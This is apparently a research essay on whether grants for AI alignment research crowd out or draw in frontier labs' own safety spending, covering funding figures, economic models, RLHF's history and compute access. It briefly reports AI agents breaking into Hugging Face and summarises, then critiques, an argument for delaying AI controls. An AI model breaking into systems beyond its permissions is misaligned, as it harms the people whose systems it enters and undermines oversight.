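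*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also signed contracts for about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. About $70 billion of that is due within a year, compared with the NIH's entire annual budget of around $48 billion.

The main philanthropic funders of AI safety are growing quickly too, by their own accounts:

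| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | The largest funder in the field | On course to more than double |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $177 million by June |
| Macroscopic | Less than a third of its 2026 plan | Up to $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $30–40 million | $20–40 million planned |

Adding these figures up would give a misleading total, because some funders give money to one another and the figures include policy work and training as well as alignment research. Government programmes are also small compared with lab budgets. The Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, started with £15 million in 2025.

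Even if philanthropic funding doubled to $440 million in 2026, it would equal only about 2% of what Anthropic, one of several frontier labs, spent on computing in the first nine months.

Public money may draw in private R&D even when it is a small share of a field's funding. The public share was large in biomedicine, but not in the field of the energy grants that Howell studied. The Department of Energy awarded about $150 million in those grants in 2012, while ExxonMobil alone spent around $1 billion on R&D. The grants still seem to have drawn in private money, because the winners were short of cash.

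Frontier labs are not short of cash. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and another $36.3 billion in short-term investments. A grant could still change how much Anthropic spends on alignment, but only by changing what that spending is worth to the company.

### What labs spend on safety

The best comparison for alignment grants is the labs' own alignment spending, but labs disclose very little about it. If Anthropic had spent 1% of its operating expenses on alignment in the third quarter of 2026, that would have been $175 million, nearly as much as philanthropists gave the whole field in all of 2025. At 5%, it would have been $875 million. Anthropic may well spend more on alignment than all outside funders combined, but nobody outside the company knows how much more.

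One difficulty is deciding which spending counts as safety. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell, and researchers may use the same computers for alignment and capability experiments. A lab could therefore report a much larger safety budget just by reclassifying existing spending.

What labs say about safety also depends on the audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its filing for investors, to sound like a normal business. Labs have the opposite incentive when they talk to regulators or job applicants.

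Public promises are not a reliable guide either. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling superhuman AI. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, and Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in 2024 that it had never come close to getting that share.

This secrecy makes crowding out very hard to detect. If a lab the size of Anthropic cut its alignment budget by $100 million in response to a grant, the cut would be about 0.6% of one quarter's operating expenses. Ordinary changes in the price of computing would hide it.

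### How a grant changes what a lab spends

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they paid. Research that makes an AI catastrophe less likely is an example, since it protects rival labs and the public as well as the lab that does it.

In *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (1983), Peter Warr studied how people pay for public goods. Suppose two shipping companies fund a lighthouse, one giving $60,000 and the other $40,000. If somebody takes $10,000 from the first company and gives it to the second, Warr's result implies that each will give $50,000. The total is still $100,000 and each company has as much money left over as before, so neither has a reason to do anything different.

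Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* that this can fail if somebody loses more money than they were already giving. A second exception matters more for grants. If the new money comes from somebody who was not contributing before, existing contributors cut back by less than the full amount, because the gift leaves them better off and they spend part of the gain on the public good. A lab that puts 5% of any extra money into alignment would respond to a $100 million grant for the same work by cutting its own spending by $95 million, so the grant would add only $5 million of research.

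A simple model shows how the effect depends on what the grant pays for. Suppose a lab's gain from alignment research, in millions of dollars, is

B√(s + g) − s

where s is the lab's own spending, g is the grant and B measures how much the research is worth to the lab. The square root means that returns diminish, so four times as much research is worth only twice as much. Choose B so that (B/2)² = 500, which makes B about 44.7.

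The lab will keep spending until another dollar of research is worth one dollar to it. In the model, this happens when B/(2√(s + g)) = 1, so s + g = (B/2)² = 500. With no grant, the lab spends $500 million.

Suppose a foundation gives $100 million to a university for research that the lab would otherwise have done itself. The lab still wants $500 million of research in total, so it cuts its own spending to $400 million, which is complete crowding out. The lab's gain rises from $500 million to $600 million, so the full value of the grant goes to the lab.

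The result changes if the university instead produces a tool that makes the lab's own alignment work 10% more productive. The lab's gain is then 1.1·B√s − s, which is largest when it spends (1.1·B/2)². That is 1.21 times the earlier $500 million, or $605 million, so the grant has crowded in $105 million.

Real grants may do some of both. A grant that replaced $100 million of the lab's work and also made the rest 10% more productive would leave the lab spending $505 million. An economist who looked only at the lab's budget would conclude that the grant had almost no effect.

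### Why a larger budget can magnify the effect

The next table repeats the calculation for labs of different sizes, with the same $100 million grant.

| Lab's alignment budget without the grant | Change if the grant is a substitute | Change if the grant makes the lab 10% more productive |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | −$50 million | +$10.5 million |
| $500 million | −$100 million | +$105 million |
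| $5 billion | −$100 million | +$1.05 billion |

If a grant is larger than a lab's budget, it adds some research even when it is a pure substitute for the lab's own spending, because the lab can't cut more than it spends. With a $100 million grant, a lab that was spending $50 million would stop completely, and the total would rise from $50 million to $100 million. A lab that was spending $100 million or more could offset the whole grant. Above $100 million, the size of the lab's budget makes no difference to crowding out, because the lab has no reason to cut by more than the grant replaces.

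Crowding in has no such ceiling in the model, because a better method raises the value of everything the lab does with it. To draw in $100 million, a grant would have to make alignment work about 9.5% more productive at the $500 million lab, while 1% would be enough at the $5 billion lab.

The last row of the table is probably too optimistic. A lab that spends $5 billion on alignment would have many more ideas of its own, so it would be harder for outsiders to improve its work by 10%. But once someone finds a better way to monitor AI agents, a lab can use it on a million agents as easily as on a thousand. A modest grant could therefore plausibly improve a very large programme by 1%.

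Productivity gains can also reduce spending. The model assumes the lab can choose how much safety it wants. Suppose instead that it only wants to meet a fixed standard, perhaps set by a regulator, that used to cost $500 million to meet. With work that is 10% more productive, the lab can meet the same standard for about $413 million. The grant has still made safety cheaper, but the lab spends less on it.

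The model may also exaggerate crowding out because it treats outside work as a perfect replacement for the lab's own. James Andreoni argued in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) that people also value the act of giving, so they cut their own donations by less than a dollar for each dollar somebody else gives. Companies may behave similarly for their own reasons. If customers, recruits and regulators credit a lab only for the safety research it does itself, the lab will want to keep doing some of it.

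### When a field is underfunded

Even when research is underfunded, a grant may not increase the total spent on it. Suppose a second lab benefits just as much from the same research, whoever pays for it. Each lab stops spending once the total reaches $500 million, because another dollar would then bring it less than a dollar in benefit. If the two labs acted together, they would count both benefits and spend $2 billion. The research is therefore underfunded by $1.5 billion, yet the labs would still offset a $100 million substitute grant in full. An outside funder could raise the total only by giving more than $500 million.

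If a line of research would help the public but bring a lab no benefit, so that B is zero, the lab would spend nothing on it with or without a grant. Economists call this a corner case. A $100 million grant then adds $100 million of research, because the lab has no spending to cut. The grant can't crowd in lab spending either, because making the lab's work 10% more productive has no effect if the lab isn't doing any. The grant is therefore worth whatever the outside researchers produce with it.

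The corner case can apply to one topic even if a lab has a large alignment budget overall, so a company's total budget doesn't much help a funder decide whether to pay for a particular project. The funder needs to know what labs would spend on that topic, which depends on whether they would have done the same research anyway.

### Donors whose money depends on the labs

The gap between labs and outside funders may narrow, because the AI boom is making many potential donors rich. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations, Stan reports. His projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe separately estimated at least $37 billion a year, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes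 for a charitable windfall* (2026). Both figures cover all charitable causes, and alignment is a small one.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes where the charitable money would come from. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which was worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion of their own shares. The company matches these pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, which could add another $53 billion. Its seven founders have also said they will give away 80% of their stakes, worth about $112 billion at the listing price, but they can change their minds.

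Without the founders' pledges, the total was about $156 billion when the shares traded at $95. Two trading days later, the shares closed at $87.64 and the total was down to $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $1.6 billion, around seven times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025.

Little of this money has reached charities so far. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until late 2027 for most of theirs. Some shares will go into donor-advised funds, which let people take a tax deduction now, choose a charity later, and pay out with no deadline. Anthropic's announced giving includes $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco, with a food bank among the first recipients, and $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs.

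Donation matching also makes it harder to separate lab budgets from outside funding. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion charge for its matching programme in the third quarter of 2026, paid in shares instead of cash. If an employee's matched donation goes to an alignment nonprofit, part of the money comes from the company, though the employee chooses who gets it. The gap between lab budgets and grants would look smaller if a researcher counted the company's contribution as outside funding instead of lab spending.

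The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has even more on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on its tax filing. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion, almost all in OpenAI shares and rights to shares. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of its assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the foundation is not legally a private foundation.

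The OpenAI Foundation has since sped up its giving. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). Much of this is for causes other than AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for medical and biological data. The foundation's "resilience" programme, run by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers the safety of AI models as well as biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

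PierreChuzeville's model estimates how much money might reach AI safety in the narrow sense. In its central scenario, the money available each year jumps from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation can both turn shares into cash. In that scenario, the field could use only about $920 million of this well in the first year, partly because the number of researchers is limited. These numbers depend on guesses about share prices and donors' priorities, and PierreChuzeville says the model is not a forecast. Still, more money may become available than the field can spend well.

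### Why this differs from a government budget

Government funding isn't always steady. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then let it stagnate for years. But the budget didn't depend on drug companies' share prices, so its effect on their research is easier to isolate.

Money from AI wealth lacks that independence. Suppose a lab's share price doubles. The lab can now raise money cheaply, so it increases its alignment budget from $500 million to $700 million. Donors who own its shares feel richer and increase their grants from $100 million to $200 million. The share price caused both increases, but someone comparing the two years might conclude that each extra grant dollar had drawn in two dollars from the lab.

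If investors lose confidence in AI, labs may cut alignment research that does not help them sell products, and donors whose wealth depends on the labs' value will have less to give at the same time. A government could maintain or increase its funding. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the labs now depends on how highly investors value them, and this scrutiny might matter most just after an accident has lowered their valuations.

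The connection also has an advantage. High valuations probably mean that investors expect AI to become much more capable, which is when alignment research is most urgent. A donor who holds AI shares will have more to give in that situation than one who holds government bonds. This works best if the donor sells shares and sets the money aside before a crash.

Donors with AI shares may also be reluctant to fund research that could hurt the companies, such as a study showing that a model is too dangerous to release. Coefficient Giving's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. AsiaOne reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it. That removes the personal gain, but the nonprofit will still have less to give away if Anthropic's shares fall.

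As with Warr's lighthouse, this money could also add less than it seems to. Anthropic's founders control a majority of its shareholder votes and plan to give away most of their wealth. If they care about the total amount of alignment research, they could pay for it through the company or through their own foundations. They might then offset a large donation to an outside group by spending less inside the lab, leaving the total unchanged. There is no evidence that they plan to do this. Government grants don't carry this particular risk, because a government has no lab budget to cut.

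## Would the labs have done the same research anyway?

Like other companies, labs mostly skip research they can't profit from, so a funder needs to know how a lab makes money from an alignment result.

### Patents, secrets and products

Drug companies patent the medicines they develop from public discoveries, but frontier labs rely much less on patents. According to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), OpenAI filed 27 US patent applications in 2025, Anthropic filed seven, and Google filed 671. The true numbers may be higher because patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months, but this delay also affects Google's count.

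OpenAI patents some of its work. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) counted eleven OpenAI patents and applications published that year, and reported that the company was seeking unusually fast decisions. But PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) found that OpenAI patents its products, not its model designs, pretraining (the long first stage of training) or alignment methods.

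A lab that invents an alignment method can keep it secret or publish it, in which case rivals may copy it. Either way, the lab makes money from the method only indirectly. The most reliable way is to use it to improve the product, because customers will pay for a model that does what they ask. A lab also saves money if its models cause fewer accidents, since accidents can lead to lawsuits and new regulations.

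Reputation is a less dependable reward. The essay *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* argues that the AI safety movement was wrong to expect users, regulators and investors to favour careful companies. That is one person's opinion, but Trout gives a reason to take it seriously. Business customers have trouble judging how safe a particular model is, so they may go by the whole industry's reputation. A careless lab then benefits from its rivals' good behaviour, and its accidents hurt them.

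After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant owners realised that one operator's mistake could ruin them all, so they set up a joint body to inspect each other's plants. AI labs could pay for safety research together for the same reason.

### From safety research to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known alignment method to become a commercial success. People compare a model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

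Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, when it was still a nonprofit. Many researchers at the time thought training models on human judgements would cost too much to be practical. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the aim was to get a basic method working so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as how people can supervise an AI whose work they can't easily judge.

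OpenAI's alignment team later used the method on GPT-3, then the company's largest language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, as they described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. On tasks that required using only the text provided, the new models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

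The extra training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models. Companies do not need grants to act on such a result. Later in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Trout notes that labs have since refined the method extensively and that it remains central to their systems. A grant to improve ordinary RLHF today would probably replace work that labs would do anyway.

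It is harder to say whether a company would have paid for the early work. Christiano thinks others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. A commenter replied that the early work must then have been "net-neutral". Christiano disagreed, arguing that doing something sooner or differently can matter a lot.

Another commenter doubted that RLHF was so inevitable. The commenter said that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. DeepMind did, however, train a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF in 2022. Most companies were slow to use a profitable method that was available to them. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year or two, they gave the field that much more time to find its weaknesses, but nobody knows how long the delay would have been without them.

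RLHF also shows which parts of a safety problem a company will pay to solve. The new models followed instructions better, including harmful ones. When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to be as biased as possible, the models produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The team also acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman AI.

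The InstructGPT researchers also worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on other tasks. Their first version did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original kind of training back in. They warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax. A safety method that makes a model noticeably less useful may therefore never reach customers, even if a grant pays for the research.

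Alignment also differs from medicine, where companies spend heavily on turning a public discovery into a drug. Applying RLHF to GPT-3 was cheap. If other alignment methods are equally cheap to apply, a lab could adopt an outside group's discovery without increasing its alignment budget much.

### When alignment money draws in capability research

Economists who count drug patents don't have to worry much about whether the extra research is the right kind, because the NIH wants more medical research and those patents are a reasonable sign of it. But private money that follows alignment research may go into making AI more powerful, which some alignment funders would consider harmful.

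In the discussion of Christiano's post, a commenter guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano gave more credit to the free, convenient chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model. He thought that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well as RLHF.

Other commenters compared two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, because OpenAI had used full RLHF only on the later one. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. But the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may also have changed the training data, and models that differ little on ordinary questions could still differ a lot when users try to provoke them.

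The commenter put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size could make AI as capable as people arrive one or two weeks sooner. The commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks. The gap between these guesses shows how hard this kind of spillover is to estimate. An economist who counted only private R&D would record the $10 billion as a large crowding-in effect.

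Outside alignment work can also help capability research by freeing up a lab's resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that the company can move between research, training and customers. Gan models a lab that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. Those shares are assumptions, but they give a sense of scale.

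If outside researchers did a fifth of this lab's safety work and the lab moved the computing it saved into capability research, the capability share would rise from 50% to 51%. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of computing, so it would increase by about 1%. The lab would finish 18 months of development about three days early. The effect is small because the safety share was already small. A result that makes AI much easier to sell could speed up capability research far more, as the argument over RLHF suggests.

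Gan also points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and that genuine safety work can advance capabilities. This would make it hard to enforce a rule that a lab must spend a certain share of its computing on safety, or a grant agreement in which a lab promised to match outside money with its own safety spending.

### The case that grants only free up lab money

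One AI safety writer argued in September 2026 that a lot of outside funding may achieve very little, because labs already have commercial reasons to fund safety. The argument covers both what labs choose to spend and how they respond to accidents.

Suppose the next dollar of safety research would earn a lab $1.20 and the next dollar of capability research would earn it $1.50. The lab will move money to capability research until the two returns are equal. If a nonprofit then gives the lab a safety result it wanted, the next dollar of safety research becomes less valuable, so the lab moves more money to capabilities. Safety ends up roughly where it would have been without the nonprofit's work. The writer applies the same reasoning to people who take safety jobs at labs, and advises funders against supporting work that a lab might produce itself within a couple of months.

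The argument that labs would have done the research anyway is a good reason not to fund small improvements to RLHF. It is less convincing for other work, because it assumes that labs notice every profitable project and start it promptly, which most labs did not do with RLHF. It also assumes that outside work substitutes for the labs' own work rather than complementing it.

A funder can require grantees to publish solutions that a lab might otherwise keep to itself, which helps labs that would never have paid for the work. The writer sees publication as a disadvantage because published work can free up money at every lab that uses it, but this can't happen at a lab that was spending nothing on the problem.

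The writer also makes some exceptions. People who care about preventing a catastrophe may do better work than people who only want a model to pass its tests. Some labs may spend more on safety than is good for their profits. If a lab is unusually responsible, saving it money could be a benefit.

Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing for investors gives some evidence of how far one lab will go alone. On that reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow the development of more capable models only if the whole industry does. This is roughly what the argument predicts, since the lab accepts the safety measure that is easy for it and leaves the harder one to a collective agreement. But a filing for investors is weak evidence of how much safety research a company would do.

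### Could preventing accidents weaken the pressure for safety?

The other part of the argument compares safety work to a thermostat. After accidents, companies, governments and the public become more aware of the risks and respond with more safety work. As that work prevents accidents, people worry less and safety work declines again. On this view, a grant that prevents visible failures may only replace effort that those failures would have prompted.

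The writer's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The writer thinks companies have seen much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security since then. This is plausible, but the example is a single incident, and nobody has measured how much it raised labs' safety spending. A company might also respond to an accident by fixing the particular fault, or by hiding the next accident, without doing the research that would prevent a different kind of failure.

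The writer also argues that preventing warning signs could be slightly harmful while AI systems are still too weak to take over the world, because a frightening accident might persuade governments to agree to a treaty. Once AI systems are strong enough to take over if nobody restrains them, good controls become essential. The writer therefore suggests that labs should perhaps not install some controls yet, though researchers could develop them in the meantime.

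That is the weakest step. It requires someone to know when AI is about to become dangerous enough, and the writer admits not knowing when that will be and says it could be soon. Controls also take time to build and test, so a lab that waited for clear evidence might install them too late. Accidents can hurt people, and the treaty that is supposed to follow may never come.

Even if the thermostat works as described, some research makes warning signs easier to see. For example, a test that detects a model deceiving its users gives people more reason to worry. The writer mostly recommends work outside this cycle, such as ambitious alignment research that doesn't affect current products, ways to check that countries are keeping to a treaty, and political campaigning. None of these is close to what a lab would fund to protect its sales.

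*Notes on risk compensation* deals with a related worry, which is that a lab may use better safety methods to justify building more dangerous systems. The effect is easy to see in a simple model. Let C be the capability a lab chooses and S the amount of safety research available to it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety research. The lab chooses C to maximise

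(k + C)e^(−C/S)

where k is how much the people at the lab value a world without advanced AI, and a catastrophe is worth zero. The best choice for the lab is C = S − k, as long as S is larger than k.

If k is 1 and safety research, S, is 2, the lab chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is about 61%. If grants doubled S to 4 and the lab kept its capability at 1, the chance of survival would rise to 78%. But the lab would instead raise its capability to 3, and the chance would fall to 47%.

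*Notes on risk compensation* cautions that a model that includes only this effect isn't realistic for any field. Labs may build more capable systems mainly because their rivals do, in which case their choice of capability (C) depends little on safety (S), and extra safety research reduces the risk. The model still shows that a lab could spend more on alignment, which would look like evidence of crowding in, while the danger grows.

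### Who pays for everyday safety

Labs and their business customers both pay to make AI safer, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how they share the work. In the model, one lab sells access to its AI to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the lab and the agencies can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training data.

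The lab moves first. An agency then tops up the lab's work until it has as much safety data as it wants, so the amount it adds is

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

where k_m is the total the agency wants, n is the amount of data the lab has paid for, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the lab's general data suits the agency's particular needs.

Suppose an agency wants the equivalent of 100 units. If the lab's data is worth 60 units to it, the agency adds 40. If the lab's data is worth 80, the agency adds 20 and the total is still 100. The total rises only once the lab provides more than 100 and the agency adds nothing. Until then, extra safety work by the lab only saves the agency money. A grant-funded public dataset would probably have the same effect, although Tsoy doesn't model such grants.

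Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with a safer chatbot wins customers from its rivals but adds little to the industry as a whole. This isn't necessarily too much spending for society. When Tsoy includes the benefit to consumers of cheaper or better services, the agencies overspend only if enough of them sell similar services, and never if there are just two. Even this measure leaves out any harm that errors cause consumers directly.

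The lab, by contrast, may spend too little. Its safety data helps every agency, but the lab has to bargain over fees and receives only part of the benefit. For example, suppose ρ is one half, the agencies pay a subscription, and the lab gets half the gains from each deal. As long as the agencies are still adding data of their own, the lab will pay for only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit.

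A grant can also make safety work cheaper for companies instead of paying for some of it directly. In Tsoy's model, companies always want more data when it gets cheaper, but they don't necessarily spend more on it. If doubling the data halves the error rate, halving the price leads an agency that relies on its own data to collect about 41% more while spending about 29% less. The earlier lighthouse-style model of a lab's budget gave the opposite result for spending because it put no limit on how much a lab could gain from alignment, whereas an agency in Tsoy's model can gain no more than what it loses from errors. A grant could therefore make AI safer while reducing companies' own spending, which would look like crowding out in their accounts.

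Tsoy's results are theoretical and cover only frequent, relatively minor errors that become rarer as companies add training data, not catastrophic risks. A travel agency will notice if its chatbot gives bad advice every week, and can complain to the lab or switch to another. But it has no similar way to learn that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, and it has little reason to pay to reduce that chance when most of the victims would be other people.

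### Trout's case for public grants

Trout bases the case for public grants on the upfront costs and spillovers of exploratory research. Many experts doubt that small improvements to methods such as RLHF will be enough for much more capable systems. Some want to replace current designs with ones that are safe from the start or come with mathematical guarantees, which would take scientific breakthroughs.

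Trout adds that whole fields of safety research, such as how to control untrustworthy AI systems, are only a few years old, so there is plenty of basic work left. The paper concludes that public grants "remain essential".

In the survey that Trout relies on, 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research should get more priority. When the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, fewer people chose the strongest answer, "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected.

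Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends making insurance against AI catastrophes compulsory, which could benefit such companies. Trout says the employer did not pay for the research. Under this plan, insurers would fund some safety research because fewer disasters would mean fewer claims. But Trout does not expect them to pay for research into speculative new ways of building AI, which has no bearing on the products they already insure, so grants would still have to cover it.

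Spillovers probably make labs do less basic safety research than society would want, but a funder can't assume that they do none. OpenAI paid for its work on RLHF and published it, even though rivals could copy it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies now do a growing share of safety research, as they already do with the development of the most advanced models.

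### Sorting research by what labs would pay for

The table below applies these arguments to five kinds of alignment research.

| Research | Commercial value to a lab | Likely response to outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions and stop inventing facts | High, because customers notice | Use the results and do less of the same work |
| Monitoring and controlling AI agents | High for common failures, lower for rare and severe ones | Adopt good methods and adapt them to its own systems |
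| Testing for dangerous abilities or hidden goals | Mixed, because a bad result can delay a release | Keep running its own tests, and perhaps do more if outsiders find problems |
| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | Uncertain, and probably some years away | Continue its own programme and borrow useful ideas |
| New designs with safety guarantees, and methods for superhuman AI | Low for current products | Change little until the work looks practical |

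The top row has the best support, since RLHF is a documented case and Tsoy's model supports the same conclusion. The placement of the three middle rows is a matter of judgement, and someone inside a lab might well order them differently. Trout's argument supports the bottom row, but it doesn't include figures for what labs spend on such work. Trout expects that insurers of AI catastrophes would pay for research on controlling AI agents and testing for dangerous abilities, and possibly for interpretability. If so, this research is worth money to whoever has to pay for a disaster, and labs may undervalue it because they would bear only part of the cost.

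The bottom row is close to the corner case, in which a grant adds research but draws in no lab money. Crowding in is more likely in the middle rows, where labs have their own programmes and outsiders may still find things the labs have missed. A funder who wants more alignment research in total might reasonably prefer the bottom row, even though a study of lab budgets would find no effect.

A topic can also move up the table. In 2017 RLHF belonged near the bottom because few people expected it to be practical. Five years later it was part of the most successful AI product yet made. Monitoring AI agents probably became more valuable to labs after the Hugging Face break-in. A grant made before such a change can bring the research forward by years, but the same grant made afterwards may pay for work several labs have already started.

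## Can outsiders do useful work without frontier compute and models?

An NIH grant can usually pay for a complete experiment. Scientists used public money to engineer a hepatitis C virus that would grow in the laboratory, and they didn't need a drug company's permission to study the virus. But some alignment experiments require training a model that only a frontier lab can afford or examining one that the lab keeps private, so a grant can pay the researcher's salary without making the experiment possible.

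Outsiders who can't run an experiment can neither replace a lab's work on it nor make that work more productive. Anthropic has argued that effective safety research needs close contact with frontier AI systems. The company has an interest in this argument, since it helps justify building such systems. The claim is also much truer of some kinds of alignment research than of others.

### What each kind of research costs

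| Research | Example | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Proving that a training method is safe under certain conditions | Up to about £450,000 |
| Experiments on open-weight models | Training a model on a narrow task to see how its other behaviour changes | Up to $50,000 of computing |
| Tests through a paid interface | Holding 20,000 short conversations with a lab's model | About $1,000 |
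| Work with internal access | Checking how fast a lab is progressing against its own records | Half a year of one person's time, and the lab's permission |
| Large training runs | Trying a new alignment method on a frontier-sized model | Unknown, but a lab can spend billions of dollars a year on training |

Theoretical work needs the least equipment. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project, a British-led fund, chose its first 60 projects as its total funding reached £27 million. The projects are probably not all theoretical. They would receive an average of £450,000 each if the fund has committed all its money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the fund, partly to support ideas that people can pursue outside frontier labs.

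Anyone can download an open-weight model, look inside it and retrain it. The $50,000 in the table is the largest grant offered in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). The company, which makes the open-weight model Inkling, gives the money as credits for Tinker, its model-training service. Many experiments cost less than $50,000. If a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, rents for $3 an hour, running eight for two weeks costs about $8,000.

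Labs sell access to their released models through an interface that lets researchers send questions and read the answers, but not look inside the model. The $1,000 in the table is based on an assumed price of $25 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) and conversations of 2,000 tokens each, though prices vary. AI agents cost more to test because they can work for hours. At the same price, a thousand runs of a million tokens each would cost $25,000, which an ordinary grant could cover.

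Internal access is harder to buy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of work for one person, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A modest grant could pay for that much work, but only if Anthropic agreed to give the researchers access.

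Large training runs are out of reach because of their cost. The research group Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. That is about 26 times the $160 million that Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes as the funder's largest AI safety grant. The $4.1 billion covers many experiments, so a single run would cost less.

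### The compute gap between universities and companies

Universities have largely stopped building the most capable models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from academia. In a survey from the same year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

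More recent papers suggest that experiments outside the labs are still small. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined the GPU use reported in papers at leading language processing conferences. Of the 2025 papers that gave a number, only 11.7% used nine or more GPUs. The median paper reported enough hardware for 1,248 trillion calculations per second, up from 91 trillion in 2020, but four of Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020, can do as much. Papers with industry authors tended to report more capacity. Only about half of the 2025 papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, so the true figures could differ somewhat.

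Small experiments may still be influential. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers about large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 lead authors. Papers that used more computing tended to get more citations. But the amount of computing was not strongly related to whether the authors worked in universities or companies, which is surprising given how much more computing the labs have.

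This is probably because both studies cover published papers. They leave out labs' large unpublished experiments and ideas that academics never tried because they had no way to test them. Citations are also a poor guide to whether a lab has used a result. The studies are good evidence that people can do respected research with a few GPUs, but they can't show how much of alignment research needs more.

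A funder can close part of the gap by paying to rent computers, which would give outsiders the chips they need for most experiments on open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, although OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it supports to consider larger computing budgets.

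### Do findings from open models hold for frontier models?

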